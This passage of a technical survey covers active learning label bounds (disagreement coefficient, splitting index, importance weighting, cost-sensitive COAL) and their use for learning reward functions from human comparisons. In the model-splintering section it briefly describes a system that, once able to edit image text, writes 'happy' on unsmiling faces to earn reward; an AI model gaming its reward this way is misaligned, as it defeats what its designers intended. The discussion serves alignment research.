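CAL requests a label whenever two remaining hypotheses disagree on a case, even if only one of a million hypotheses labels it + and the rest label it −. The answer will almost certainly be −, which eliminates one hypothesis. A case that divides the million evenly takes the same effort to label, and either answer eliminates half of them.

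*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example of how many labels this can waste. There are N hypotheses and N + log2 N equally likely cases. Each of the first N cases is labeled + by exactly one hypothesis, a different one for each case. On the other log2 N cases, the digit cases, a hypothesis's labels are the binary digits of its number. For N = 2^20 (about a million), the labels of the 20 digit cases are enough to identify the correct hypothesis. CAL takes the cases in random order and would request about 91,000 labels on average, because it rarely draws a digit case and otherwise eliminates one hypothesis at a time.

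### Even splits

A greedy learner queries the case that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. In the example, it chooses the digit cases and needs 20 labels. Dasgupta proved in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) that this rule is approximately as good as any other.

Suppose the class is finite, the labels have no noise, and some strategy can always find the correct hypothesis in V with m queries. If every answer is the label that most of V gives to the queried case, the strategy still ends with one hypothesis, so the answers contradict the other |V| − 1. On at least one of the m cases, the minority must therefore contain at least (|V| − 1)/m hypotheses. The greedy learner chooses a case with a minority at least as large, so either answer eliminates at least that many hypotheses. Each query thus eliminates at least 1/m of the remaining wrong hypotheses, and about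 m ln|H| queries eliminate them all. For m = 20 and |H| = 2^20, the guarantee is about 277 labels.

Counting hypotheses works badly if the class is infinite or ε is above zero, because a query may separate thousands of hypotheses that are all nearly the same. The splitting index, from Dasgupta's 2005 paper, instead counts pairs of hypotheses that differ on more than a share Δ of the cases. A label eliminates a pair if it contradicts at least one member. A case ρ-splits a finite set of these pairs if each possible label would eliminate at least a share ρ of them. The splitting index is the largest ρ such that, for every finite set of these pairs near h*, a random case ρ-splits the set with probability at least τ.

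To use the index, a learner can start with about (1/ε)^d hypotheses, chosen so that every hypothesis in the class is close to at least one of them. These form at most (1/ε)^(2d) pairs, so about (2d/ρ) ln(1/ε) queries eliminate all pairs more than Δ apart. The learner then halves Δ and repeats until Δ reaches ε, using on the order of (d/ρ) log²(1/ε) queries in total.

For thresholds with uniform cases, ρ = 1/2. Each pair has a left and a right member, more than Δ apart. The learner queries a case that lies less than Δ to the right of the median left member. If the answer is −, it eliminates every pair whose left member is at or below the median, which is at least half of them. If the answer is +, it eliminates every pair whose right member lies beyond the case, which includes every pair whose left member is at or above the median, again at least half. A random case falls in that interval with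 probability Δ, so τ = Δ.

For intervals, ρ can be as small as ε. If we pair the all-negative rule with each of the 999 slots from the earlier example, a negative answer eliminates only one of the 999 pairs. Dasgupta proved that a learner with fewer than about 1/τ unlabelled cases needs at least about 1/ρ labels, so the factor 1/ρ is unavoidable in general.

### What the extra queries protect

Like binary search, greedy splitting can't recover from one wrong label. Price and Zhou also point out that the learner's queries are predictable, so the noise may fall exactly on them. An adversary who corrupts the right 14 labels in a pool of 10,000 (0.14%) can lead binary search to any threshold.

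The noise-tolerant variants of CAL request labels for random cases throughout the region of disagreement. If a share ν of all cases have wrong labels, at most ν/P(DIS(V)) of the requested labels are wrong, wherever those cases lie. With ν = 0.001 and a region that holds a tenth of the cases, that is at most 1%. Because the requested labels are also a fair sample of the region, A² can compare hypotheses without assuming anything about the noise.

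Zhang's *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction* attributes CAL's "mellow" querying to this style of proof. According to the survey, researchers have extended even splitting to independent random errors and a few other kinds of noise, but it is unclear how to extend it to the agnostic setting. CAL's extra queries therefore have a purpose, but a learner may not need all of them.

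### Querying near the boundary

For planes through the centre of a sphere in k = 100 dimensions, and a ball of radius 0.01 around the correct plane, the band of disagreement holds about 25% of the cases. But each plane in the ball differs from the correct one on at most 1% of cases, nearly all of them close to the boundary. For a plane at the edge of the ball, a narrower band with 5% of the cases contains about 98% of these differences. Each case in the rest of the region is in dispute only because a few planes tilt almost directly towards it.

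Margin-based learners, which Balcan, Broder and Tong Zhang proposed in 2007, query only the narrower band:

1. Train a separator on the labels so far.
2. Request labels for random cases within a set distance of its boundary.
3. Choose the separator with the fewest mistakes on these labels, among those close to the previous one.
4. Reduce the distance and repeat.

The share of cases in the band shrinks roughly in proportion to the target error, so in each round the learner needs only a roughly constant error rate inside the band, and about k labels are enough for that. It reaches error ε with k·log(1/ε) labels, up to logarithmic factors, compared with CAL's bound of k^1.5·log(1/ε). If the constants are equal, this saves a factor of √k, which is ten for k = 100. Zhang reports the same order, k·log(1/ε), for the splitting method.

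These guarantees hold only for separators through the centre and for a restricted family of distributions, which includes normal distributions once the features have been transformed to be uncorrelated with equal variance. Margin-based learners tolerate bounded and Tsybakov noise, but they require the noise parameters as input to achieve the best bounds. According to Zhang, it is unclear how wide the band should be under arbitrary noise.

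### Allowing a few wrong guesses

*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) gives a version of this idea that works for every hypothesis class and any noise. It starts from El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free classifier, which must abstain whenever even one hypothesis disagrees. If the classifier is allowed to disagree with each hypothesis on a small share η of cases, it can abstain much less.

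Take m unlabelled cases z_1, …, z_m. For each one, the classifier predicts + with probability ξ_i, predicts − with probability ζ_i and abstains with probability γ_i. These three add up to 1. A linear program minimises the total γ_1 + … + γ_m, subject to the condition that for every h in V,

Σ over cases with h(z_i) = + of ζ_i, plus Σ over cases with h(z_i) = − of ξ_i, is at most ηm.

The learner then draws its queries at random, in proportion to the abstention probabilities. In a round with target error r, it sets η = r/64. The cases it skips can change the difference in error between two hypotheses by at most 2η, or r/32, so leaving them out of the comparison preserves the guarantee under noise.

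Write φ(r, η) for the smallest abstention probability that is possible for the ball B(h*, r). With η = 0 this is the probability of the region of disagreement, and the largest value of φ(r, 0)/r is the disagreement coefficient θ. The new label bound replaces θ with

q = the largest value of φ(r, r/256)/r over the rounds,

and is of order q · log(1/ε) · (d log q + log log(1/ε)) without noise. Allowing errors can only reduce the need to abstain, so q never exceeds θ(ε). A similar replacement improves the agnostic bound.

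For planes through the centre, q does not grow with the dimension. A band containing a fraction of about 6.5r of the cases keeps the errors outside it below r/256. So q is at most about 6.5 in any high dimension, while θ is about 25 for k = 100 and 250 for k = 10,000. In the earlier example of 100 hypotheses that each differ from h* on a separate 1% of cases, the method gains almost nothing, because with r = 0.01 the classifier has to abstain 99.6% of the time.

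Zhang and Chaudhuri's method saves labels but requires a lot of computation and unlabelled data. The linear program can have up to (em/d)^d distinct constraints. For d = 10 and a target error of 0.01, the algorithm prescribes more than ten trillion unlabelled cases.

### Close to the best possible number

A bound with a smaller coefficient may still be far from what the best learner could achieve on the same cases. Price and Zhou compare their algorithm directly with that learner. Let m* be the smallest number of queries with which any algorithm can succeed on the given distribution of cases, whatever the labels, as long as some hypothesis has an error of at most ν. If ε is at least a constant multiple of ν, their algorithm needs at most about

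(m* + log(1/δ)) · log(|H|/δ)

queries, where m* refers to a problem whose ν and ε differ from the original ones by constant factors. For an infinite class, the size of a finite set of hypotheses that comes within ν of every hypothesis replaces |H|.

This comparison is stricter than Hanneke and Yang's minimax comparison, which also takes the worst distribution of cases. In the digit example, a minimax learner has to allow for a distribution with no digit cases, while Price and Zhou's algorithm uses the digit cases if they exist.

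It changes even splitting in two ways to handle noise. First, a label that contradicts a hypothesis multiplies that hypothesis's weight by e^(−1/5), or about 0.82, instead of eliminating it. Second, the algorithm draws each query at random from many cases that split the total weight well. If these cases make up a tenth of the distribution and the algorithm chooses evenly among them, noise on a share ν of all cases can corrupt at most a share 10ν of the answers on average.

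Most of the weight can still gather on a cluster of similar but wrong hypotheses. These hypotheses agree on nearly every case, so no case appears to split the weight well. The algorithm therefore halves the cluster's weight when choosing queries, which gives the other hypotheses more influence.

Price and Zhou also prove that finding a query strategy within a factor of c·log|H| of the best, for some constant c > 0, is NP-hard in general, even without noise. The proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element. For example, to confirm one hypothesis, a learner needs a small collection of cases that together contradict all the others, and each case "covers" the hypotheses it contradicts. The result limits only efficient algorithms, since a learner with unlimited computing time could search through all strategies and find the best.

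The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the numbers of hypotheses and cases, which is still far too slow for large classes. It also requires a known distribution and the ability to query any case. Price and Zhou leave open how well their results apply to a finite pool.

For a finite pool of n cases, Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, ask how a learner should spread its queries. Suppose it queries case x_i with probability λ_i and weights the label by 1/(nλ_i), to correct for the uneven sampling. The number of labels it needs is then about log(|H|/δ) times

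ρ*(ε) = min over λ, max over h ≠ h* of [Σ over cases where h and h* differ of 1/(λ_i n²)] / max{err(h) − err(h*), ε}².

The numerator bounds the variance of the estimated difference in error between h and h*, and the denominator is the square of the difference the learner must detect. Because ρ* depends on the actual errors, the bound is smaller than in the worst case when few hypotheses have error close to that of h*.

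In one example, a pool has 10,000 cases and there are 9,900 wrong hypotheses. Each is wrong on the same 100 cases and on one other case unique to it. The label of any of the 100 shared cases eliminates every wrong hypothesis. CAL requests 99 labels on average before it reaches a shared case. A learner that directs half its queries to the shared cases needs two queries on average to reach one. The disagreement coefficient is 99, and ρ* is below 4.

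Katz-Samuels and colleagues show that their bounds are never worse than those based on θ, up to logarithmic factors, and can be smaller by a factor of about √n. The best λ depends on the unknown labels, so their algorithm recalculates it in rounds as labels arrive. The number of labels it uses is within a factor of log(1/ε) of the bound, but the algorithm is too slow to use. A second version runs on an ordinary training routine and needs slightly more labels. Price and Zhou note that these bounds are not always close to the smallest possible number of queries.

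### Probabilities and weights instead of a version space

A training routine returns one good hypothesis, but most of the methods above need information about all the plausible ones. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) gives two further reasons to avoid version spaces. An approximation error can permanently exclude the best hypothesis. The labels are also a biased sample, so developers who later switch to another hypothesis class can't freely reuse them.

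Importance-weighted active learning avoids these problems by querying at random. The learner gives each new case a query probability p > 0 and requests the label with that probability. It counts the case 1/p times if it gets the label and zero times otherwise. A case with p = 0.1 has one chance in ten of counting as ten cases. The average count is p · (1/p) = 1, so the weighted error rate of any hypothesis, even one outside the learner's class, equals its true error rate on average.

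To choose p, the learner of Beygelzimer and colleagues makes two fits, as in the two-fit test. One is the best hypothesis on the weighted data, and the other is the best hypothesis that gives x the opposite label. Let G be the difference between their weighted error rates. At the kth case, the learner sets p = 1 if G is at most

√(C₀ ln k/(k − 1)) + C₀ ln k/(k − 1),

where C₀ is of order log(|H|/δ). For larger G, p falls roughly in proportion to 1/G² + 1/G. With C₀ = 2 and 10,000 earlier cases, the limit is 0.045. If G is 0.4, the formula gives a p of about a quarter, because its constants make p fall slowly at first.

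After n cases, the error is about as low as a passive learner's with n labels. The expected number of labels is at most about

2θνn + θ√(C₀ n log n),

plus a smaller term. If ν = 0 and θ is bounded, the count still grows like √n, where CAL's grows with a power of log n. A case about which the learner is nearly certain still has some chance of a query, and over a long run these queries add up.

*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) introduced Active Cover, which combines this weighting with a region of disagreement. Outside the region it infers labels, as CAL does. Inside, it looks for the smallest query probabilities P(x) that still allow reliable comparisons with the current best hypothesis h_m. For every hypothesis h, the average of 1/P(x) must stay below a limit b(h), where cases outside the region and cases on which h and h_m agree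 count as zero. The limit is looser for hypotheses that already look bad.

Without listing these conditions, the algorithm repeatedly calls the training routine to find the hypothesis that most violates its limit, then raises P(x) where that hypothesis differs from h_m. P(x) ends up low for cases where only one hypothesis disagrees with the rest and high for cases that split the good hypotheses evenly. Huang and colleagues describe a problem in which most cases have only one disagreeing hypothesis and their labels are equally likely to be positive or negative. Active Cover makes on the order of √n queries there, while the earlier efficient methods query a constant fraction of all n cases.

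Solving for the probabilities takes many calls. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of order n^1.5 to n², which is between 1 million and 100 million calls for 10,000 cases, ignoring constants. They therefore used an online approximation in their experiments, which keeps a fixed number of hypotheses and updates them with each case. Like the two-fit test, the theory also assumes that every fit is exact.

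### Tests on 22 data sets

Huang and colleagues describe their 2015 comparison as the first experimental analysis of all the efficient agnostic methods. It covered 22 two-class data sets, each with between a thousand and a million cases. All the learners trained linear classifiers with online logistic regression. They chose queries from the first 80% of each data set, with budgets that doubled from 10 labels to 10,240. Huang and colleagues measured the error on the remaining 20% and repeated the experiment for nine random orders of the data.

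The table shows the average reduction in the area under the curve of error against the logarithm of the number of labels, relative to a passive learner with default settings. It includes passive learning because tuning the passive learner's learning rate also reduces the error. The CAL-style methods query every case where G is below a margin and infer the other labels.

| Method | Best settings for each data set | One setting for all data sets |
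|---|---|---|
| Active Cover, online version | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| CAL-style, simple margin | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| CAL-style, margin depends on error rate | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| Importance weighting, simple margin | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Importance weighting, margin depends on error rate | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

With the best settings for each data set, active learning gains five to seven percentage points over tuned passive learning. A real user could not find these settings without a large set of labelled cases to test them on. With one setting for all data sets, the largest gain is 2.3 points, from a CAL-style learner that queries every case within its margin, and Active Cover does no better than passive learning. The CAL-style learner's lead over the other active methods is small compared with the variation between random orders, so the result is weak evidence for its query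 rule. The result does show that a more selective rule can lose its theoretical advantage when users cannot tune it.

Much of the tuning concerns C₀, because the value the theory prescribes is so cautious that users replace it with a smaller constant. The best constant is hard to know before many labels arrive. The efficient algorithm of Katz-Samuels and colleagues calculates its margins from the hypotheses and cases and has no such constant to set. In their own experiments, it outperformed importance weighting and Active Cover on four image classification tasks.

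## Candidate reward extensions as hypotheses

The bounds so far are on the number of labels a learner needs to find a good binary classifier. A reward function outputs numbers, so applying the bounds to rival rewards first requires defining the hypotheses, cases and labels. Rival rewards arise when several features match the same feedback but later stop occurring together.

### Features that come apart

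Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives an example with labelled images. Images of smiling people have "happy" written on them, images of unsmiling people have "sad", and the system receives its reward for the first kind. Once it can change the text, it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. The expression and the text predicted the reward equally well during training, so one can't tell from the training labels which of the two the reward should follow.

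Armstrong calls the response concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses the narrower term value extrapolation when the concept is a value, a preference or a reward function. An old concept can have one successor or several. Armstrong's example is temperature, which led both to a precise physical quantity and to the study of how warmth feels.

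Extrapolating a reward takes two steps. The system first generates candidate rewards that fit the labels, such as one for smiling faces and one for the word "happy". It then chooses among them, for example by asking a person about an image that the candidates score differently. Active learning theory covers only the second step, and no series of questions can find the right reward if the first step didn't generate it.

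It is not obvious which candidates to generate. Armstrong describes a set of images that each show two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, one above the other. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label. Unlabelled images from the new situation narrow the choice. If they include a zero above a one, the candidates worth separating are "top digit" and "bottom digit", but other candidates matter if the left and right halves of the digits vary independently.

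The choice also depends on those new images. The candidates all agree on the training images, so the region of disagreement has probability zero there and CAL would never request a label.

### From rewards to labels

A reward R can be treated as a hypothesis that classifies pairs of outcomes (a, b). It labels a pair + if R(a) > R(b) and − if R(a) < R(b). A person supplies the true label by saying which outcome is better.

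| Active learning | Learning a reward |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Candidate reward |
| Case | Pair of outcomes, or a situation that calls for a decision |
| Label | A person's judgment |
| Version space | Candidates that fit all the judgments so far |
| Region of disagreement | Pairs that two remaining candidates put in opposite orders |
| Error rate | Share of pairs that a candidate orders differently from the person |
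| Realizable setting | Some candidate matches every judgment |

For Armstrong's images, both candidates rank a smiling face marked "happy" above an unsmiling face marked "sad", so asking about that pair wouldn't help choose between them. They rank a smiling face marked "sad" and an unsmiling face marked "happy" in opposite orders, so if one candidate is right, a single answer about that pair is enough to identify it.

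Some pairs are ties. The text reward gives the same value to two images marked "happy", whatever the faces look like. The learner can leave such pairs out or allow "no difference" as a third answer.

### Rewards that lead to the same decisions

Disagreement can't be defined as a difference in the values that two rewards assign. The rewards R and 2R give different values to every outcome whose value isn't zero, but they order every pair of outcomes the same way. No comparison could eliminate one and keep the other, so under that definition the region of disagreement would never shrink. The same is true of R and R + 5.

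In tasks with many steps, rewards can also differ by potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, and let γ be the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. The shaped reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, and the total discounted reward changes by

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the task always ends in states where Φ is zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. This term is the same for every plan that starts at s_0, so the best plan stays the best. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger five metres away, γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance in metres. The shaped reward adds one point for each metre the robot moves closer to the charger and subtracts one for each metre it moves away. Every route to the charger, including those with detours, therefore gains exactly five points.

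If the learner shows people short clips from the middle of a route, the two rewards can rank the clips differently, because the shaped one gives higher scores to clips that end nearer the charger. The learner would then use labels to distinguish between rewards that lead to identical behaviour. Comparing complete routes from the same starting point avoids this.

Another option is to count two candidates as disagreeing only when they would lead to different actions. The two cleaning rules from the introduction differ about dirt under the rug, but a robot that can carry all the dirt outside with no extra effort satisfies both and need not ask. This takes fewer labels, but the result may not carry over to new situations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a shopper, Alice, whose software buys flights. In training, the best choice is a $7 nonstop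 flight whether or not the reward penalises overnight flights, so the decision reveals nothing about that penalty. Later the software buys a cheap overnight flight she does not want. A comparison between two flights she would not have bought in training, at $6 and $8, would have revealed the penalty. Comparisons like this help more if the situations will change, but otherwise decisions are enough.

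### Disagreement about numbers

Sometimes people can rate each option instead of comparing two. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) extends disagreement-based learning to this case with an algorithm called COAL. Each situation x has K options, and each option y has a cost between 0 and 1, which could be one minus a reward on the same scale. The goal is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

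1. For each option, keep every cost function whose squared error on past answers is close to the lowest.
2. In a new situation, find the lowest and highest cost that the remaining functions give to each option.
3. Rule out any option whose lowest cost is above the smallest of the highest costs, because it can't be the best.
4. If more than one option is left, request the cost of each one whose range is wider than a limit. For the ith situation, the limit is 1/√i.

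The table uses invented costs to show what COAL would do with four ways of dealing with dirt on a floor. The limit is 0.1 in the 100th situation. The smallest of the highest costs is 0.28.

| Option | Range of predicted costs | Request the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum it up | 0.22 to 0.28 | No, the range is too narrow |
| Carry it outside | 0.10 to 0.30 | Yes |
| Sweep it under the rug | 0.15 to 0.80 | Yes |
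| Leave it on the floor | 0.50 to 0.90 | No, it can't be the best |

The remaining functions disagree widely about the last option, but querying it could not change the decision, so a learner that queried every wide range would waste a label on it. COAL also ignores small disagreements about the best option, much as Zhu and Nowak's later method does for probabilities.

The label bounds use two versions of the disagreement coefficient. Let F(r) be the set of functions whose decisions cost at most r more than the best ones on average. Then

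θ₁ = sup over ψ, r > 0 of (ψ/r) · P(some option passes both tests),

where an option passes if the functions in F(r) disagree about whether it is the best and their predictions of its cost span more than ψ. The second coefficient, θ₂, adds up these probabilities over the options. So θ₁ is used to count the situations a person has to look at, and θ₂ the individual ratings.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues assume that the class contains the true expected costs. If the best option is also always better than the others by a fixed margin, and θ₁ and θ₂ are bounded, the number of ratings over n situations grows only with powers of log n. Without the margin, the bound grows in proportion to n, so it guarantees little or no saving. COAL was also tested in a simulation on news articles with 103 topics, where the cost of a wrong topic was its distance from the right one in a tree of topics. It reached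 a lower cost than passive learning did, using a sixteenth as many ratings.

### Eight candidates

The number of questions is easy to count when the list of candidates is short. Suppose one of eight candidates is right and every answer is correct.

In the first list, the candidates for a cleaning robot differ on three points: whether hidden dirt matters, whether noise at night matters, and whether moving people's papers matters. Each combination of yes and no is one candidate, so there are 2³ = 8 candidates. Asking about hidden dirt leaves four, then asking about noise leaves two, and asking about papers leaves the right one. Three questions are always enough, and no method with yes-or-no answers can guarantee fewer, because at least one of the two answers to each question leaves at least half of the candidates.

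In the second list, one candidate is a default, and each of the other seven departs from it in a single situation of its own. These seven situations form a star set around the default. When the learner asks about one of them, an answer that departs from the default identifies the right candidate, while an answer that matches the default eliminates only the candidate that departs there. Confirming the default therefore takes seven questions, which equals CAL's limit of k − 1 queries for eight candidates. If all eight candidates are equally likely, the learner needs 35/8, or about 4.4, questions on average.

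A better query rule makes no difference in the second list, because every question about a single situation has the same effect. But the learner can instead use a region query, which asks whether the default is right in all of situations 1 to 4. Either answer leaves four candidates, so three questions are enough again.

Allowing a small error can also remove the need for questions. If each of the seven situations makes up 0.1% of cases, each of the other candidates differs from the default on only 0.1% of cases. A learner with a target error of ε = 0.001 can then return the default without asking anything.

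### From a short list to a continuous family

These counts did not use the disagreement coefficient θ, because CAL makes at most k − 1 queries for k candidates, however large θ is. For a million candidates this limit is 999,999, which is too high to be useful, and an infinite family has no such limit.

A reward with a weight that can take any value gives a continuous family of hypotheses. Suppose the reward subtracts one point for each unit of dirt and w points for each unit of noise, with w between 0 and 1. The learner asks whether x extra units of dirt are worse than one extra unit of noise. The answer is yes if x is greater than w, so this is the threshold problem again, with θ = 2 if x is uniform between 0 and 1. Binary search finds w to within 0.001 in ten questions.

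With more features, a linear reward has the form R(a) = w·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features of outcome a and w lists their weights. Comparing a with b depends only on the sign of

w·(φ(a) − φ(b)).

Each candidate is a plane through the origin, and each case is the difference between the feature vectors of two outcomes. Multiplying the reward weights w by a positive number leaves the plane unchanged, so rewards that differ only in scale are the same hypothesis.

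If the differences point in all directions equally often, Hanneke's result for planes applies. For 20 features, θ is between about 3.5 and 14, and the savings without noise are exponential. But real pairs of outcomes may not be spread so evenly. If the differences lie around a circle, as in Dasgupta's example, θ can be as large as 1/ε. The number of questions people will have to answer therefore depends on which pairs the learner can show them as well as on the number of features.

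### Early experiments with reward queries

In 2017, Sadigh, Seshia, Sastry and Dragan used active queries to learn linear rewards for robots. As the tutorial slides *Learning Objectives and Preferences* describe it, the robot keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights and shows a person two possible courses of action. The person's answer divides the space of weights with a plane, and the weights on the wrong side become less probable but are not ruled out. A candidate that contradicts the answer by a reward difference of 1 keeps e^(−1), or about 37%, of its probability. For each pair, the robot estimates how much probability each answer would remove, and it chooses the pair for which the smaller amount is largest. This favors even splits while allowing for mistaken answers. The robot constructs the pairs itself, but it must be able to carry out both courses of action.

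Choosing the features for a linear reward is difficult. For neural network rewards, the same slides describe a 2020 method by Reddy and colleagues. It constructs hypothetical behaviour that maximises disagreement among an ensemble of reward networks while staying plausible under a learned model of the world.

Mindermann and colleagues had the learner ask the designer about reward functions rather than courses of action. They built on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the training environment. In the active version, the designer chooses the best of a few rewards or sets a few of the weights, and the learner updates its beliefs after each answer.

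It selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer given the candidate),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If each candidate determines the answer, the second term is zero, and the best yes-or-no question is an even split. For the eight candidates above, if all are equally likely, an even split gains 1 bit, while a question about one departure from the default gains 0.54. With noisy answers, the second term keeps the learner from choosing questions that are uncertain only because the person would answer them inconsistently.

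The experiments used two simple tasks: choosing one of 100 flights with 20 features each, and moving around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. There were a million possible rewards, and the learner asked 20 questions. When each question offered five rewards, selecting questions actively led to clearly better decisions in new environments than selecting them at random. A quick search that built each question one reward at a time worked as well as checking 10,000 random questions.

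A simulated designer gave all the answers and sometimes made mistakes. The learner was given the exact error rate, which would not be known for a real person. Information gain is related to disagreement, since a question on which all the candidates agree provides no information. However, Mindermann and colleagues give no bound on the number of labels.

### Generating candidates that disagree

These methods fix the family of candidates in advance. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested both steps of extrapolation, generating candidates and choosing among them, on image and text classification. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with several output heads. Each head learns to fit the labelled training data, but the heads' predictions must be close to statistically independent on unlabelled data from the new situation. Rewarding opposite predictions would not be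 enough, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another still relies on the same feature.

The learner then applies disagreement-based querying to the short list of heads. It requests labels for the cases where their predictions differ most and keeps the most accurate head.

In one test, the training images showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, so either the bird or the background could explain the labels. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels to choose the head, then measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

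| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two separately trained networks, with the same choosing step | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

The second row shows why it matters how the candidates are generated. Separately trained networks tend to rely on the same features, and labels can't help much if neither network has learned to recognise the bird. In the tests where two features matched the training labels perfectly, DivDis did better with four labels from the new situation than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

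On another task, which combined handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks, one label was enough to choose the better head. A simple calculation shows what the choice of query saves. Suppose one of two heads is perfect and the other is wrong on half of the new cases. A label from the region of disagreement settles the matter at once, while five random labels are needed to include such a case with probability above 95%. Lee and colleagues prove a bound only for random labels:

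2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ²,

where N is the number of heads and Δ is the difference in error between the best two. For N = 2, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 35 labels.

DivDis has more difficulty when there are more features to find. In a test with four pictures in each image, any of which could explain the label, four heads together recovered the digit almost perfectly. But the best head for the hardest picture reached only 53.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for a network trained for that picture alone. If that picture had been the intended feature, the right candidate would have been practically absent from the list. The gain was also small in a test on diagnosing collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, where a drain used for treatment can reveal the diagnosis. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised a standard measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.717 to 0.737.

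### A label bound for comparisons

Reward models for language models usually learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a label bound for this setting that depends on the particular problem. They assume a linear reward with true weights w* and write z for the difference in features between the two responses. A person prefers the first response with probability

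1/(1 + e^(−w*·z)).

The learner has a fixed pool of pairs and must order every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ.

Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that the order may already be clear. If the plausible differences for one pair run from 0.5 to 3.5, its first response is better, however wide that range is. If they run from −0.5 to 0.7 for another pair, plausible rewards still disagree. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

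(half the width of the range) − |estimated difference|.

For the first pair this is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and for the second it is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A value below zero means the order is settled, so the algorithm queries the second pair.

This can save many labels when a few pairs are close and the rest are easy. Suppose there are d pairs with no features in common, and the reward difference is 1 for all but one, where it is a small number g. Zhao and Jun show that asking about the most uncertain difference takes on the order of d/g² labels, while their rule takes about d + 1/g², up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and g = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants.

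Their general bound belongs to a second algorithm, which plans its questions in rounds. Once the order of a pair is clear, the algorithm no longer tries to settle it, although it may still ask about that pair if the answer helps with others. The leading term of the bound is

ρ* = min over λ, max over z of [zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z]/(w*·z)²,

where λ gives the share of questions for each pair, and H(λ) measures how much information those questions provide about the weights. The fraction has the same form as that of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, a variance divided by a squared difference. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for every algorithm. If people never prefer the better response more than 88% of the time, ρ* is at most about 1.2 times the corresponding term in the lower bound. If the limit is 99.3%, the factor is about 19.

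The other terms make the bound far too large to use as a budget. For 1,000 pairs, 20 features and δ = 0.05, the formula gives more than 11 million labels for the algorithm's warm-up round alone. The theory also depends on the linear reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that the quality of these approximations for deep networks is not yet well understood.

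### Ensembles and human answers

For deep networks, researchers usually measure disagreement with an ensemble. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) train several reward models, and each one votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are spread widely, the algorithm requests a label. Otherwise it uses the ensemble's average judgment as the label, much as CAL infers labels when its hypotheses agree. Only the language model is trained on the inferred labels, so that the ensemble isn't trained on its own mistaken labels.

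AERO was tested on three language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On the two smaller ones, it did better than three other methods for the same number of labels, though its lead over the strongest was smaller. The labels came from another reward model rather than from people. AERO also has no label bound. Unlike CAL, it divides each batch of prompts into those with more and less disagreement, so it keeps requesting labels even when overall disagreement is low, which matters for any such bound. An ensemble can also agree for the wrong reason, as the separately trained networks in the waterbird test did.

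AERO and Zhao and Jun treat close pairs in opposite ways. AERO drops a pair if its reward models, on average, give the two responses nearly equal chances of being preferred, while Zhao and Jun's learner uses most of its labels on such pairs. The difference comes from their goals. If people prefer one response 55% of the time, identifying that response with 95% confidence takes about 270 independent answers. A learner that must order every pair correctly has to collect those answers, but the two responses have nearly the same reward, so a mistake would do little harm.

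*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests querying by disagreement on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for training control systems. With simulated answers, the active version of its method did as well as or better than other algorithms on most tasks, but far worse on two. With answers from crowd workers, none of the methods learned the reward well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. The method assumes that all the answers reflect one person's preferences, so differences between the workers may partly explain this result.

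The table shows which methods query by disagreement and which have a bound on the labels their queries need.

| Method | Rule for choosing questions | Label bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Expected weight removed, related to even splitting | None in terms of ε |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Information gain | No |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Disagreement about costs and the best option | Yes |
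| Lee and colleagues | Disagreement between heads | Only for random labels |
| Zhao and Jun | Uncertainty about the order of a pair, a form of disagreement | Yes, for linear rewards |
| Singhal and colleagues | Disagreement between reward models | No |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Disagreement between plausible rewards | No |

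## Which assumptions hold for questions about reward

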